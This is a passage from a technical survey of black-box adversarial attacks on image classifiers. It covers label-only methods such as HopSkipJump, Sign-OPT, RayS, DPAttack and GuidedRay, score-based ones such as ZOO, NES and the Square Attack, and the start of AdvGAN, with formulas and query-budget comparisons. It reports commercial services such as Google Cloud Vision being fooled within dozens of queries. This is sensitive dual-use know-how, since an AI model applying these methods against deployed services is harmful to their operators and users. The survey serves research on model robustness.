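For $B=100$ and $d=150{,}528$, the cosines are about 0.021 with labels and 0.026 with scores. Their ratio is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$ in any number of dimensions, so a label-only attacker needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.6, times as many probes for the same accuracy. Hiding the scores therefore slows the attacker surprisingly little at this step. Having to return to the boundary before each estimate slows the attacker more, because labels carry no information anywhere else.

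Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a fuller formula for when $B$ isn't small. At the boundary it becomes $1/\sqrt{1+\pi(d-1)/(2B)}$, so a cosine of 0.5 would take about 79,000 probes.

An estimate with a cosine of 0.021 is 88.8° away from the true normal, but it works because the starting image is much farther from the original than the boundary is. If a flat boundary passes within 0.5 of the original and the current image lies on it at a distance of 40, the first step also has length 40. This step moves the image only 0.82 into the adversarial region, but that increases its depth, measured from the original perpendicular to the boundary, from 0.5 to 1.32. The sideways part of the step increases the distance from 40 to 57. The binary search then shrinks the whole perturbation until its depth is 0.5 again, which multiplies the distance by 0.38, to 21. Five rounds, or about 1,000 queries, reduce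 it to between 8 and 9.

However, the point is never exactly on the boundary. If it is off by $\Delta$, and a probe changes each pixel value by about $\beta$, the cosine is multiplied by $e^{-(\Delta/\beta)^2/2}$. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write $\beta\Delta$ instead of $\Delta/\beta$, which looks like a mistake because it would make wider probes do worse.) This factor is 0.61 at $\Delta=\beta$ and 0.01 at $\Delta=3\beta$, where nearly every probe lands on the same side of the boundary. HopSkipJump sets the probe length $\delta$ to $D/d$, which makes $\beta$ equal to $D/d^{3/2}$, the tolerance of its binary search. The search therefore keeps $\Delta$ from exceeding $\beta$, so the factor never falls below 0.61 on a flat boundary.

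At a distance of 10, these probes change each pixel value by about $1.7\times10^{-7}$, roughly 1/20,000 of one step in an 8-bit image, so a service that accepts only ordinary image files would round these changes away. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the probes by several orders of magnitude on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found the attack's results largely unchanged.

### What HopSkipJump saves

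Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and OPT, an attack from the same period, with equal query budgets. These are the median L2 distances on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the target model:

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Any wrong label | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
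| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Chosen label | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump gets closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does in 20,000. Its distance of 2.30 corresponds to a typical change of 1.5 steps out of 255 per pixel value.

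The saving may be smaller than the table suggests. In the run that Brendel and colleagues recorded, the Boundary Attack reduced the typical change to 1.7 steps in about 8,300 queries, while the median image here took 20,000 to reach about the same level. The two figures don't contradict each other, since the recorded run was a single one on what may have been an easy image, but the Boundary Attack's speed varies a lot.

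On ImageNet, HopSkipJump still falls well short of attacks with full access to the model when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should output. Chen and colleagues report an L2 distance of 0.96 for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, and targeted HopSkipJump did not come close to that within 25,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, it matched Carlini-Wagner after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

They also prove that the iteration converges to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, though this point may be only a local minimum of the distance. The proof assumes the true gradient instead of an estimate from labels. It also requires steps that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$, whereas the attack uses exactly $1/\sqrt t$. A separate theorem shows that the average estimate approaches the direction of the true gradient as the probes get shorter. Neither result gives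 the number of queries the attack needs.

Random answers hurt HopSkipJump less than they hurt the Boundary Attack. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced 5% of an MNIST classifier's labels at random, HopSkipJump's median distance roughly quadrupled, from 0.006 to 0.022 on their scale, whereas the Boundary Attack's grew 34-fold. HopSkipJump's increase comes mostly from its binary search. A single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and more than half of 15-query searches contain at least one. The gradient estimate is less sensitive, since wrong labels on 5% of the probes shrink its useful part by only a tenth, and 23% more probes make up for that. Their variant, PopSkipJump, replaces the binary search with one that tracks how reliable the answers are. It kept the distance at 0.006 with about 1.35 times the queries.

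### Searching in fewer dimensions

The cosine falls as the number of dimensions grows, so the attacker can try to raise it by searching in fewer dimensions. If the attack changes a 224 × 224 colour photograph only in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values to adjust, and the cosine for 100 probes rises from 0.021 to about 0.14.

That 0.14 is the cosine with the part of the normal that the blocks can represent. The cosine with the full normal is 0.14 times $\rho$, the fraction of the normal's length that lies in the smaller space. If the normal were no smoother than a random direction, $\rho$ would be $\sqrt{3{,}072/150{,}528}\approx0.143$, and the product would be 0.021 again. Restricting the search to an arbitrary subspace therefore gains nothing, and the blocks help only if normals contain more coarse, low-frequency structure than random directions do. If the blocks captured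 half of the normal's length, the cosine would be 0.07, and each probe would be worth 12 probes in the full space.

QEBA, from 2020, applies this idea to HopSkipJump. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, report that it uses subspaces derived from spatial transformations, low-frequency components or intrinsic features of images. They also test this principle with their own attack, ARS-OPT, against the ImageNet classifier Inception-v4, drawing random directions once from the full space of 268,203 dimensions and once from a space of 9,408. After 10,000 queries, the mean L2 distance was 9.30 in the full space and 3.92 in the smaller one. Normals do seem to favour coarse patterns, at least on this network.

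### Searching over directions

OPT turns the problem into an ordinary minimisation. For any direction $\theta$ from the original image, define the distance to the first adversarial point:

$$f(\theta)=\inf\Big\{\lambda>0:\ x+\lambda\tfrac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\ \text{is adversarial}\Big\}.$$

The closest adversarial example lies in the direction that minimises $f$. Although labels change abruptly, $f$ usually varies smoothly with the direction $\theta$, so the attacker can change $\theta$ slightly, measure the change in $f$ and then adjust $\theta$ to reduce $f$. This takes many queries, because each value of $f$ requires a binary search.

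Sign-OPT, by the same group, gets by with one query per nudge. It takes the new direction $\theta+\epsilon u$ and queries the point at the old distance $f(\theta)$. If that point is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and otherwise it is farther away. Each answer gives the sign of the change, and the attack averages random directions weighted by these signs. With $q$ directions at right angles to one another, Xu and colleagues give the mean squared cosine with the true gradient of $f$ as

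$$\frac1d\Big(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\Big).$$

For large $q$ this is the $2B/(\pi d)$ derived above for HopSkipJump. With 200 directions on Inception-v4's input, both formulas give a cosine of 0.022. The two attacks extract the same amount of information from a label, so any difference in their results must come from how they use the estimate.

### Using the shape of the boundary

HopSkipJump guesses a step length and corrects it afterwards. If the boundary is nearly flat, an attack can use geometry to avoid some of this guessing. GeoDA (2020) treats the boundary near the image as a plane, so the nearest adversarial point lies along the estimated normal from the image.

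CGBA (2023) searches along a semicircle whose diameter joins the original image to the current boundary point. The semicircle lies in a plane containing both points and one further direction. Every other point on the arc is closer to the original than the current boundary point is. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, its closest point to the original is the foot of a perpendicular, which lies on the semicircle by Thales' theorem. A binary search along the arc therefore finds it without having to choose a step length. If the boundary is curved, the result is approximate.

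SurFree (2021) tries directions chosen by geometric rules instead of estimating the normal to the decision boundary. This saves the hundred or more queries that HopSkipJump makes before each move.

### Hints from a substitute model

None of the attacks so far uses another model's gradients. An attacker who has a substitute model can use its gradient as a suggested direction. The Biased Boundary Attack did this in 2019 by biasing its random proposals towards the substitute's gradient.

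Xu and colleagues' PARS-OPT, from December 2025, computes a gradient on the substitute and treats it as one more direction to test. It combines this gradient with random directions perpendicular to it, then measures on the target model how fast $f$ changes along the gradient. A misleading gradient gets a weight near zero and wastes only the queries needed to measure it.

A substitute's gradient can save many queries even when it is only weakly aligned with the true one. Suppose the cosine between them is 0.1, an angle of about 84°. For Inception-v4, which has $d = 268{,}203$ input values, an estimate built from the labels of random directions would need $0.01\times\pi d/2$, or about 4,200 queries, to reach the same cosine.

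PARS-OPT still needs only labels from the target, but unlike the other attacks, it also requires the attacker to have their own model whose gradients are at least slightly related to the target's.

### The L2 attacks at equal budgets

Xu and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v4 as the target and the same query budgets for all. In the targeted tests, every attack started from the same image of a given target class. The figures are mean L2 distances:

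| Attack | Aid to the search | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| SurFree | Geometry | 38.48 | 13.82 | 23.15 |
| GeoDA | Geometry | 20.12 | 9.69 | not tested |
| QEBA | Fewer dimensions | 16.54 | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| CGBA-H | Geometry, fewer dimensions | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 |
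| ARS-OPT | Momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Momentum, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| Prior-OPT | Two substitutes | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | Momentum, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA, and Prior-OPT is a predecessor of PARS-OPT without momentum.

Much of the progress since HopSkipJump comes from searching in fewer dimensions. QEBA runs HopSkipJump in a smaller space, and after 10,000 queries its adversarial examples are less than a third as far from the original inputs. Geometry helps mainly in the early queries. SurFree does better than HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries but worse at 10,000, and CGBA-H, which uses a semicircle, does about as well as QEBA, which does not.

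Substitutes give the best results when any wrong label will do. With two of them, PARS-OPT gets closer to the original image in 2,000 queries than HopSkipJump does in 10,000. These conditions are favourable, because both substitutes, Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception, are convolutional networks like the target. The hints from substitutes were still useful in a harder test against CLIP, a quite different kind of model trained on images paired with text. With a ResNet-50 and a ConViT as substitutes, PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% of images after 10,000 queries, compared with 30.7% for ARS-OPT and 19.4% for Sign-OPT. An attack counted as successful if the root-mean-square change was below about 8 steps out of 255.

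The ranking changes when the attack must produce a chosen label. After 2,000 queries PARS-OPT is ahead of ARS-OPT-S (43.91 against 59.15, where lower is better), but by 20,000 ARS-OPT-S is far ahead, although it uses no substitute model. The substitutes' gradients towards one particular wrong class probably agree less well with the target's, so they help with the first rough approach but much less with refinement.

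ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT take their momentum from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. They keep a running record of past updates, use it to extrapolate where the search is heading and estimate the gradient there. Xu and colleagues prove that, after $T$ iterations, the expected gap between the distance found and the smallest possible one shrinks like $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT.

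The proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that $f$ is smooth and convex. But $f$ can't be convex over the whole space of directions, because lengthening $\theta$ leaves $f$ unchanged, and a convex function with that property has to be constant. Even a flat boundary breaks the assumption. If the boundary lies one unit from the original in two dimensions, at right angles to the first axis, then $f$ is 1.41 at $\theta=(1,1)$ and 1 at $(0.01,0)$. At their midpoint $f$ is also 1.41, but a convex function could be at most 1.21 there. The theorem may still describe how the search behaves close to a minimum, where a restricted form of convexity is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the closest adversarial example.

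Momentum also had mixed results. ARS-OPT uses the same sign-based estimates as Sign-OPT, but did slightly worse than Sign-OPT against Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries when any wrong label counted as success. It did 22% better at 20,000 queries when the attack had to produce a chosen label, and clearly better on CLIP.

### RayS and its successors: success within tens of queries

Unlike in the L2 case, the strongest perturbations within an L-infinity budget usually change every value by the maximum allowed amount, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each value. RayS (2020) searches these sign patterns directly, without estimating a gradient.

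RayS starts with a plus sign for every value and finds the distance to the boundary in that direction. It then splits the list of values into two blocks and flips the signs in each block in turn, keeping a flip if the boundary gets closer. It repeats this with four blocks, then eight, and so on. On an ImageNet photograph, the first 510 flips all involve blocks of at least 588 values, so in practice RayS also searches in few dimensions.

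ADBA keeps this scheme but avoids most of the binary searches that RayS uses to measure distances. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both candidates at the current best radius. If only one candidate is adversarial, ADBA keeps it, and if neither is, it keeps the old pattern. If both are, it lowers the radius until one fails. Finding out which direction is better takes fewer queries than measuring how good each one is.

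Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improve the starting pattern. Their DPAttack measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies across the clean image, draws random noise in the same proportions and uses its signs as the pattern. Building this pattern takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in such a direction, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction. The later search flips whole runs of equal signs, so it doesn't split the pattern's patches.

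Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the target and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 steps out of 255. Any wrong label counted, and the table shows success rates at equal budgets:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
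| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is mostly in the first hundred queries. Given 5,000, the last three attacks all succeed every time. The commercial services tested were vulnerable at similarly small query budgets. At the same L-infinity limit, DPAttack succeeded on all images sent to Google Cloud Vision with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. On Tencent's service, DPAttack succeeded on 75% and ADBA on 33%.

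The table's 21% success rate for HopSkipJump is hard to believe. When Chen and colleagues tested the L-infinity version, also on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the median distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so more than half of their attacks would have met a budget of 0.05. Liu and colleagues may have used the L2 version or different settings. This doesn't affect the comparison among the sign-pattern attacks, but their lead over HopSkipJump is probably much smaller than the table shows.

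They also offer the first theory of why flipping signs works, by relating RayS to FGSM, which uses the signs of the exact gradient. By their bound, random guessing would need about 15 trillion sign patterns for an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient on a CIFAR-10 image. For block-wise flipping, they prove a minimum agreement between the final pattern and the gradient's signs, reduced by any errors the search makes in choosing blocks. Expressed as a cosine, this minimum before errors is the average size of the gradient's entries divided by an upper limit on the size of the largest entry. It is small if a few pixels dominate the gradient, so the theorem helps explain why RayS works but doesn't predict how well.

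### Reaching a chosen class

A targeted attack on sign patterns is hard even to start, because most patterns never lead to the target class, however large the perturbation, and so give no boundary distance to reduce. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the difference between an ImageNet photograph and another image, kept only its signs and followed that direction. 10.1% of the directions reached the target class when the other image came from that class, compared with 0.5% when it didn't.

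GuidedRay, published in September 2026, starts from a reference image of the target class. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the image, turns the difference from the original into a sign pattern, and tests a single point in that direction. If the model doesn't return the target class, GuidedRay tries another variation. This discards some usable directions, but searching fully along each one would take many more queries. Once a test succeeds, GuidedRay switches to RayS's block flipping.

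Yuan and colleagues compared it with five other attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, at equal query budgets. The L-infinity budget was 0.03 on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 as the target, and 0.2 on ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121. These are the success rates for GuidedRay, HopSkipJump, RayS and Bounce, a more recent attack that relies on boundary geometry:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
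|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

RayS had no reference image, while the other three attacks shared one, so its zeros on ImageNet mainly show how much the reference matters. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay still clearly outperforms RayS on CIFAR-100 when both start from the same image.

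The gain over HopSkipJump on ImageNet is modest. A budget of 0.2 also lets each pixel value change by up to 51 out of 255, which is plainly visible. Adding reference images helps much more than changing the attack. With 30 images of the target class, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet at 5,000 queries rises from 40.2% to 77.4%.

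## Attacks that use confidence scores

A score-based attacker can start from the original image, because the attacker can see progress in the scores long before the label changes. A label-only attacker has to start from an image the model already gets wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the starting point distinguishes the two kinds of attack.

Most score-based attacks stay within a fixed norm budget and try to lower a margin,

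$$L(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x'),$$

where $f_k$ now stands for the score of class $k$. If the model gives a photograph 0.80 for "tiger cat" and 0.15 for "lynx", the margin is 0.65. The label changes once the margin falls below zero.

Many attacks take logarithms of the probabilities first, because a trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class. Suppose a perturbation raises the runner-up's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 in a two-class model. The margin between the two probabilities falls by only 0.0018, while the margin between their logarithms falls from 9.2 to 6.9. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) found that taking the logarithm cut the mean number of queries for their own attack, RIBA, from 579 to 107 on 200 CIFAR-10 images.

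### One derivative at a time

The most direct way to use scores is to estimate the gradient and then run a white-box attack with the estimate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, replacing the logits in its objective with logarithms of the probabilities. For each input value $i$, ZOO queries the model slightly above and slightly below the current value:

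$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h},\qquad h=0.0001,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else.

The gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 partial derivatives, one for each colour value. Estimating them with one-sided differences, which compare each changed image with the same unchanged one, takes 150,529 queries. ZOO's two-sided differences take 301,056, but their error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ instead of $h$. At ten queries a second, even the one-sided method needs more than four hours for one gradient, and an attack with 100 gradient steps would need about 17 days. A white-box attacker gets all the derivatives from one backward pass.

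In each round, ZOO picks 128 values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those values, so it never computes a full gradient. On large images, it first searches for a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges to full size, and later moves to 64 × 64. It also samples more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed a lot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that ZOO's results match those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, but that ZOO takes longer to run.

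ZOO's step $h$ is about a fortieth of the difference between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image, so its probes, like HopSkipJump's, would have to be much larger against a service that accepts only ordinary image files.

### Many derivatives at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the pixels in every query. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws $n$ random directions $u_i$ from a normal distribution and sends a pair of probes for each:

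$$\widehat{\nabla}L(x)=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]u_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the probes. The method actually estimates the gradient of the average loss over random noise around $x$, which is close to the ordinary gradient when $\sigma$ is small. The probes come in pairs because $L(x)$ is usually much larger than the change a probe causes, and subtracting one probe's loss from the other's cancels $L(x)$ and leaves only the change. The attack then takes a PGD step using the signs of the estimate.

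A query gives NES no more information about the gradient than it gives ZOO. The NES estimate from 100 random directions has about the same cosine with the true gradient as the exact derivatives with respect to 100 random pixel values. NES has an advantage because the L-infinity norm limits how far each value can move but not how many values can move. With 200 queries for one step against Inception-v3, coordinate differences give the signs of 100 derivatives, so the attacker can usefully move 100 values. NES gives a guess at all 268,203 signs. Each guess is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but if the derivatives are roughly normally distributed, moving all the values lowers the loss by $\sqrt{268{,}203/100}\approx52$ times as much in expectation as moving the 100.

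NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images against Inception-v3, using a median of 11,550 queries, with a randomly chosen target class and an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.05. Ilyas and colleagues report that it needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO. This is partly because NES solves an easier problem. It stops at the first success within the perturbation limit, while ZOO minimizes the perturbation.

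### The Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, a method that dates from 1963, instead of estimating the gradient. The L-infinity version works as follows.

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the original image. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by the full budget $\varepsilon$, at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length that follows a fixed schedule.
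3. For each colour channel, draw either $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ and add it to every value in the square. Clip the result to the norm budget and to valid pixel values.
4. Query the new image. Keep it if the margin has fallen, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from the second step until the label changes or the queries run out.

The $2\varepsilon$ in the third step keeps the search at the edge of the budget. Except in pixels that are almost black or white, every value is already $\varepsilon$ above or below the original. Adding $2\varepsilon$ moves a value from the lower edge to the upper one, and clipping brings back any value that was already at the upper edge. Each new square therefore has a uniform colour shift, whatever was there before, and with three channels there are eight possible shifts.

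Like RayS, the search stays at the edge because successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie there. The attacker therefore has no step length to tune.

The squares suit convolutional networks, which apply small filters to groups of neighbouring pixels. Changing a single pixel barely affects the score, and changes with random signs within a patch tend to cancel out. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that networks are particularly sensitive to patches in which all the pixels in a channel change in the same direction, and they chose the initial stripes for a similar reason.

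The attack starts with large squares to make fast progress, then uses smaller ones to refine the result. With 10,000 queries available, it halves the square's area eight times, at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 image, their sides start at 50 pixels and end at 3.

Every query in the Square Attack tests a possible next image, whereas estimating a gradient takes many queries before the image changes at all. The attack only has to check whether the margin fell, and a square that doesn't lower it wastes one query. Because the attack compares images that differ by large amounts, a misleading slope right around the current image doesn't matter, so the attack is useful against gradient masking.

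The L2 version is more complicated because all the pixels share one budget, so strengthening the perturbation in one place requires weakening it elsewhere. The attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth loss eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. One of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for the Square Attack's square-shaped updates, so the guarantee covers only a variant of the attack. The practical evidence is stronger. In untargeted L-infinity attacks on several ImageNet networks, the Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly.

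### Reinforcement learning against random squares

RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, stores the result of every query and learns from it, whereas the Square Attack discards failed squares. Its design comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through rewards. For each image, RIBA trains two small components from scratch. The "actor" is a normal distribution over perturbations, with an adjustable mean and spread for every value. The "critic" is a neural network with a single hidden layer of six units that predicts the logarithmic margin a perturbation will produce.

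RIBA samples a perturbation from the actor, queries the target once and adds the result to its records. It then updates the critic 40 times on those records and the actor 120 times on the critic's predictions, without further queries. The gradients for these updates come from the critic, which the attacker owns. In effect, RIBA fits a tiny substitute for the target's loss during the attack.

Krone and colleagues ran RIBA and the Square Attack with the same limit of 10,000 queries, on 9,498 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the query counts cover successful attacks only:

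| Target model | L-infinity budget | Square, success | Square, mean / median queries | RIBA, success | RIBA, mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 100% | 147 / 67 | 100% | 107 / 50 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 99.6% | 221 / 31 | 99.2% | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.05 | 99.9% | 204 / 102 | 100% | 311 / 79 |

RIBA clearly beats the Square Attack only on the CIFAR-10 model. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on that model but ran the Square Attack with its suggested settings. On Inception-v3, the Square Attack has a lower median and mean number of queries, although RIBA does better on the hardest 5% of images, with a median of 1,484 queries against 2,442. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that doesn't rely on convolutions, RIBA has the lower median but a much higher mean. Krone and colleagues suspect that the stripes work poorly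 on transformers, which would explain the Square Attack's higher median but not its lower mean.

RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the same as PGD with 10,000 gradient steps. The test didn't include the Square Attack, so it provides little evidence about which black-box attack is stronger.

RIBA can also send its queries in batches. With eight perturbations per batch, the average number of calls to the model fell from 107 to 24, but the number of images sent rose to about 190. Batching therefore helps against a service that is slow to respond, but not against one that charges per image. Krone and colleagues call batching a unique advantage of RIBA, but the probes within one NES estimate don't depend on one another either, so an attacker could batch those too.

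### General-purpose optimisers

A black-box attack is also a hard test problem for general optimisation methods. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, point out that standard test suites seldom go beyond 1,000 dimensions, while an ImageNet attack has 150,528. They first ran a simple local search many times on the same images. Different random seeds led to different perturbations of varying quality, so the problem has many local optima, and a method that searches more widely could in principle do better.

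They then tested seven methods that evolve a population of candidate perturbations: a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, the Grey Wolf Optimizer and a method called INFO. Each used 500 candidates for up to 500 generations, or up to 250,000 evaluations per run. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the evolutionary algorithm had the highest success rate, 82%. At 0.01, no method exceeded about 5%. On ImageNet, the highest success rates were 90% at a budget of 0.1 and 100% at 0.2, and every method failed at 0.01.

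These are weak results for an attack. In Krone and colleagues' test, the Square Attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with less than a third of the 0.1 budget and an average of 147 queries. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two studies attacked different networks and Zarzecki and Arabas didn't include the Square Attack. They also left every optimiser at its default settings, because they wanted to benchmark optimisers more than to build a better attack. Their success rates are all multiples of 1/77 on CIFAR-10 and 1/20 on ImageNet, which suggests small samples of 77 and 20 images.

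Zarzecki and Arabas describe the reported times to a first success as queries, but many are exactly 1.0 with no variation, which makes sense only if they count generations of 500 candidates. When the objective had no penalty for large perturbations, every success on CIFAR-10 had a reported time of 1.0. Random sampling in the first population probably found those perturbations, with little contribution from the optimisers.

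To use fewer queries, *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss at untested points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The model also implies a distribution over the gradient, even though the attacker observes only scores. GRAPE first sends a few queries where they most reduce the uncertainty about the gradient. It then moves in the direction with the largest expected drop in loss, assuming the loss drops. An earlier method maximised only the probability of a drop, so it couldn't distinguish an estimated slope of −2 ± 1 from one of −0.2 ± 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of reducing the loss, but the expected drop is ten times as large for the first.

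GRAPE needed an average of 341 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,123 for the best competing Bayesian method and 3,222 for random search. However, Suwandi and Yin allowed a perturbation budget of 0.2, more than six times the 8/255 with which the Square Attack averaged 147 queries, also on a ResNet-18. Their main comparison doesn't include the Square Attack. Of these three 2026 studies, only the one by Krone and colleagues compares a new method with the Square Attack at equal budgets, and the result is mixed.

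### When the service hides or rounds the scores

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues described several services that didn't return full confidence scores. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only the top classes. The number of classes varied, and their scores didn't add up to one. Google Photos showed labels without any scores.

An attacker who wants any wrong label loses little when the lower scores are missing, because they can still see whether the current top label's score is falling. The missing scores matter more when the attacker wants a particular label that isn't in the returned list. In that case, Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the target class, as a label-only attacker would. They then alternate between moving the image closer to the original, while keeping the target class in the list, and raising that class's score.

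They measured the cost of each restriction on Inception-v3, with a budget of 0.05 and random target classes. The last column applies the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai charged at the time, ignoring its free allowance:

| Information returned | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
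| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The label-only version needs so many queries because it builds its own score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the model still returns the target label.

Rounding hides an attacker's progress where the model is most confident. If a two-class model is 99.99% sure of its label and the service rounds scores to two decimals, the score stays at 1.00 until the true probability drops below 0.995. By then the attacker has covered 43% of the way to the decision boundary, measured by the difference between the logits, without seeing any change. Rounding most affects attacks that make tiny changes to the input, such as ZOO, because the two queries ZOO compares usually return the same rounded score. The Square Attack changes a whole square patch at once, which is more likely to change the rounded score, but it also discards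 any square that leaves that score unchanged.

The label-only row in the table makes confidence scores look more useful than they are today, because label-only attacks have improved considerably since 2018. For untargeted attacks at a budget of 0.05, the Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3, while the label-only DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries on ResNet-50. The networks differ, but the gap in queries looks small.

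The gap has also narrowed for targeted attacks. A perturbation that uses the whole L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a 224 × 224 image has an L2 norm of about 19. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance fell below 19 somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, roughly as many as NES needed with full scores. The two attacks aren't interchangeable, because an L2 perturbation of this size can still exceed 0.05 at individual pixels, but the more than 200-fold difference in the table had largely disappeared by 2019.

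## AdvGAN and its use of a substitute model

The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and the Square Attack run a new search for every image, so an attacker who uses thousands of queries on one photograph will need about as many for the next. AdvGAN, introduced by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, instead trains a neural network in advance. The network takes an image and returns a perturbation for it in a single pass.

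AdvGAN takes its name from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained in competition with each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The word "adversarial" in GAN refers to this competition, not to adversarial examples. AdvGAN adds a third network, the classifier that the attacker wants to fool.

### Three networks and three losses

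The generator $G$ takes the original image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size. The sum $x+G(x)$ goes to the classifier $f$ and to the discriminator $D$. Three losses determine how the generator's weights change.

The adversarial loss measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's chosen label $t$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E_x\,\ell_f\big(x+G(x),\,t\big).$$

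Here $\mathbb E_x$ is an average over the training images. For $\ell_f$, Xiao and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner term $h$ with $\kappa=0$, so images that already fool the classifier add nothing to this loss.

The GAN loss rewards perturbed images that look real:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb E_x\log D(x)+\mathbb E_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big).$$

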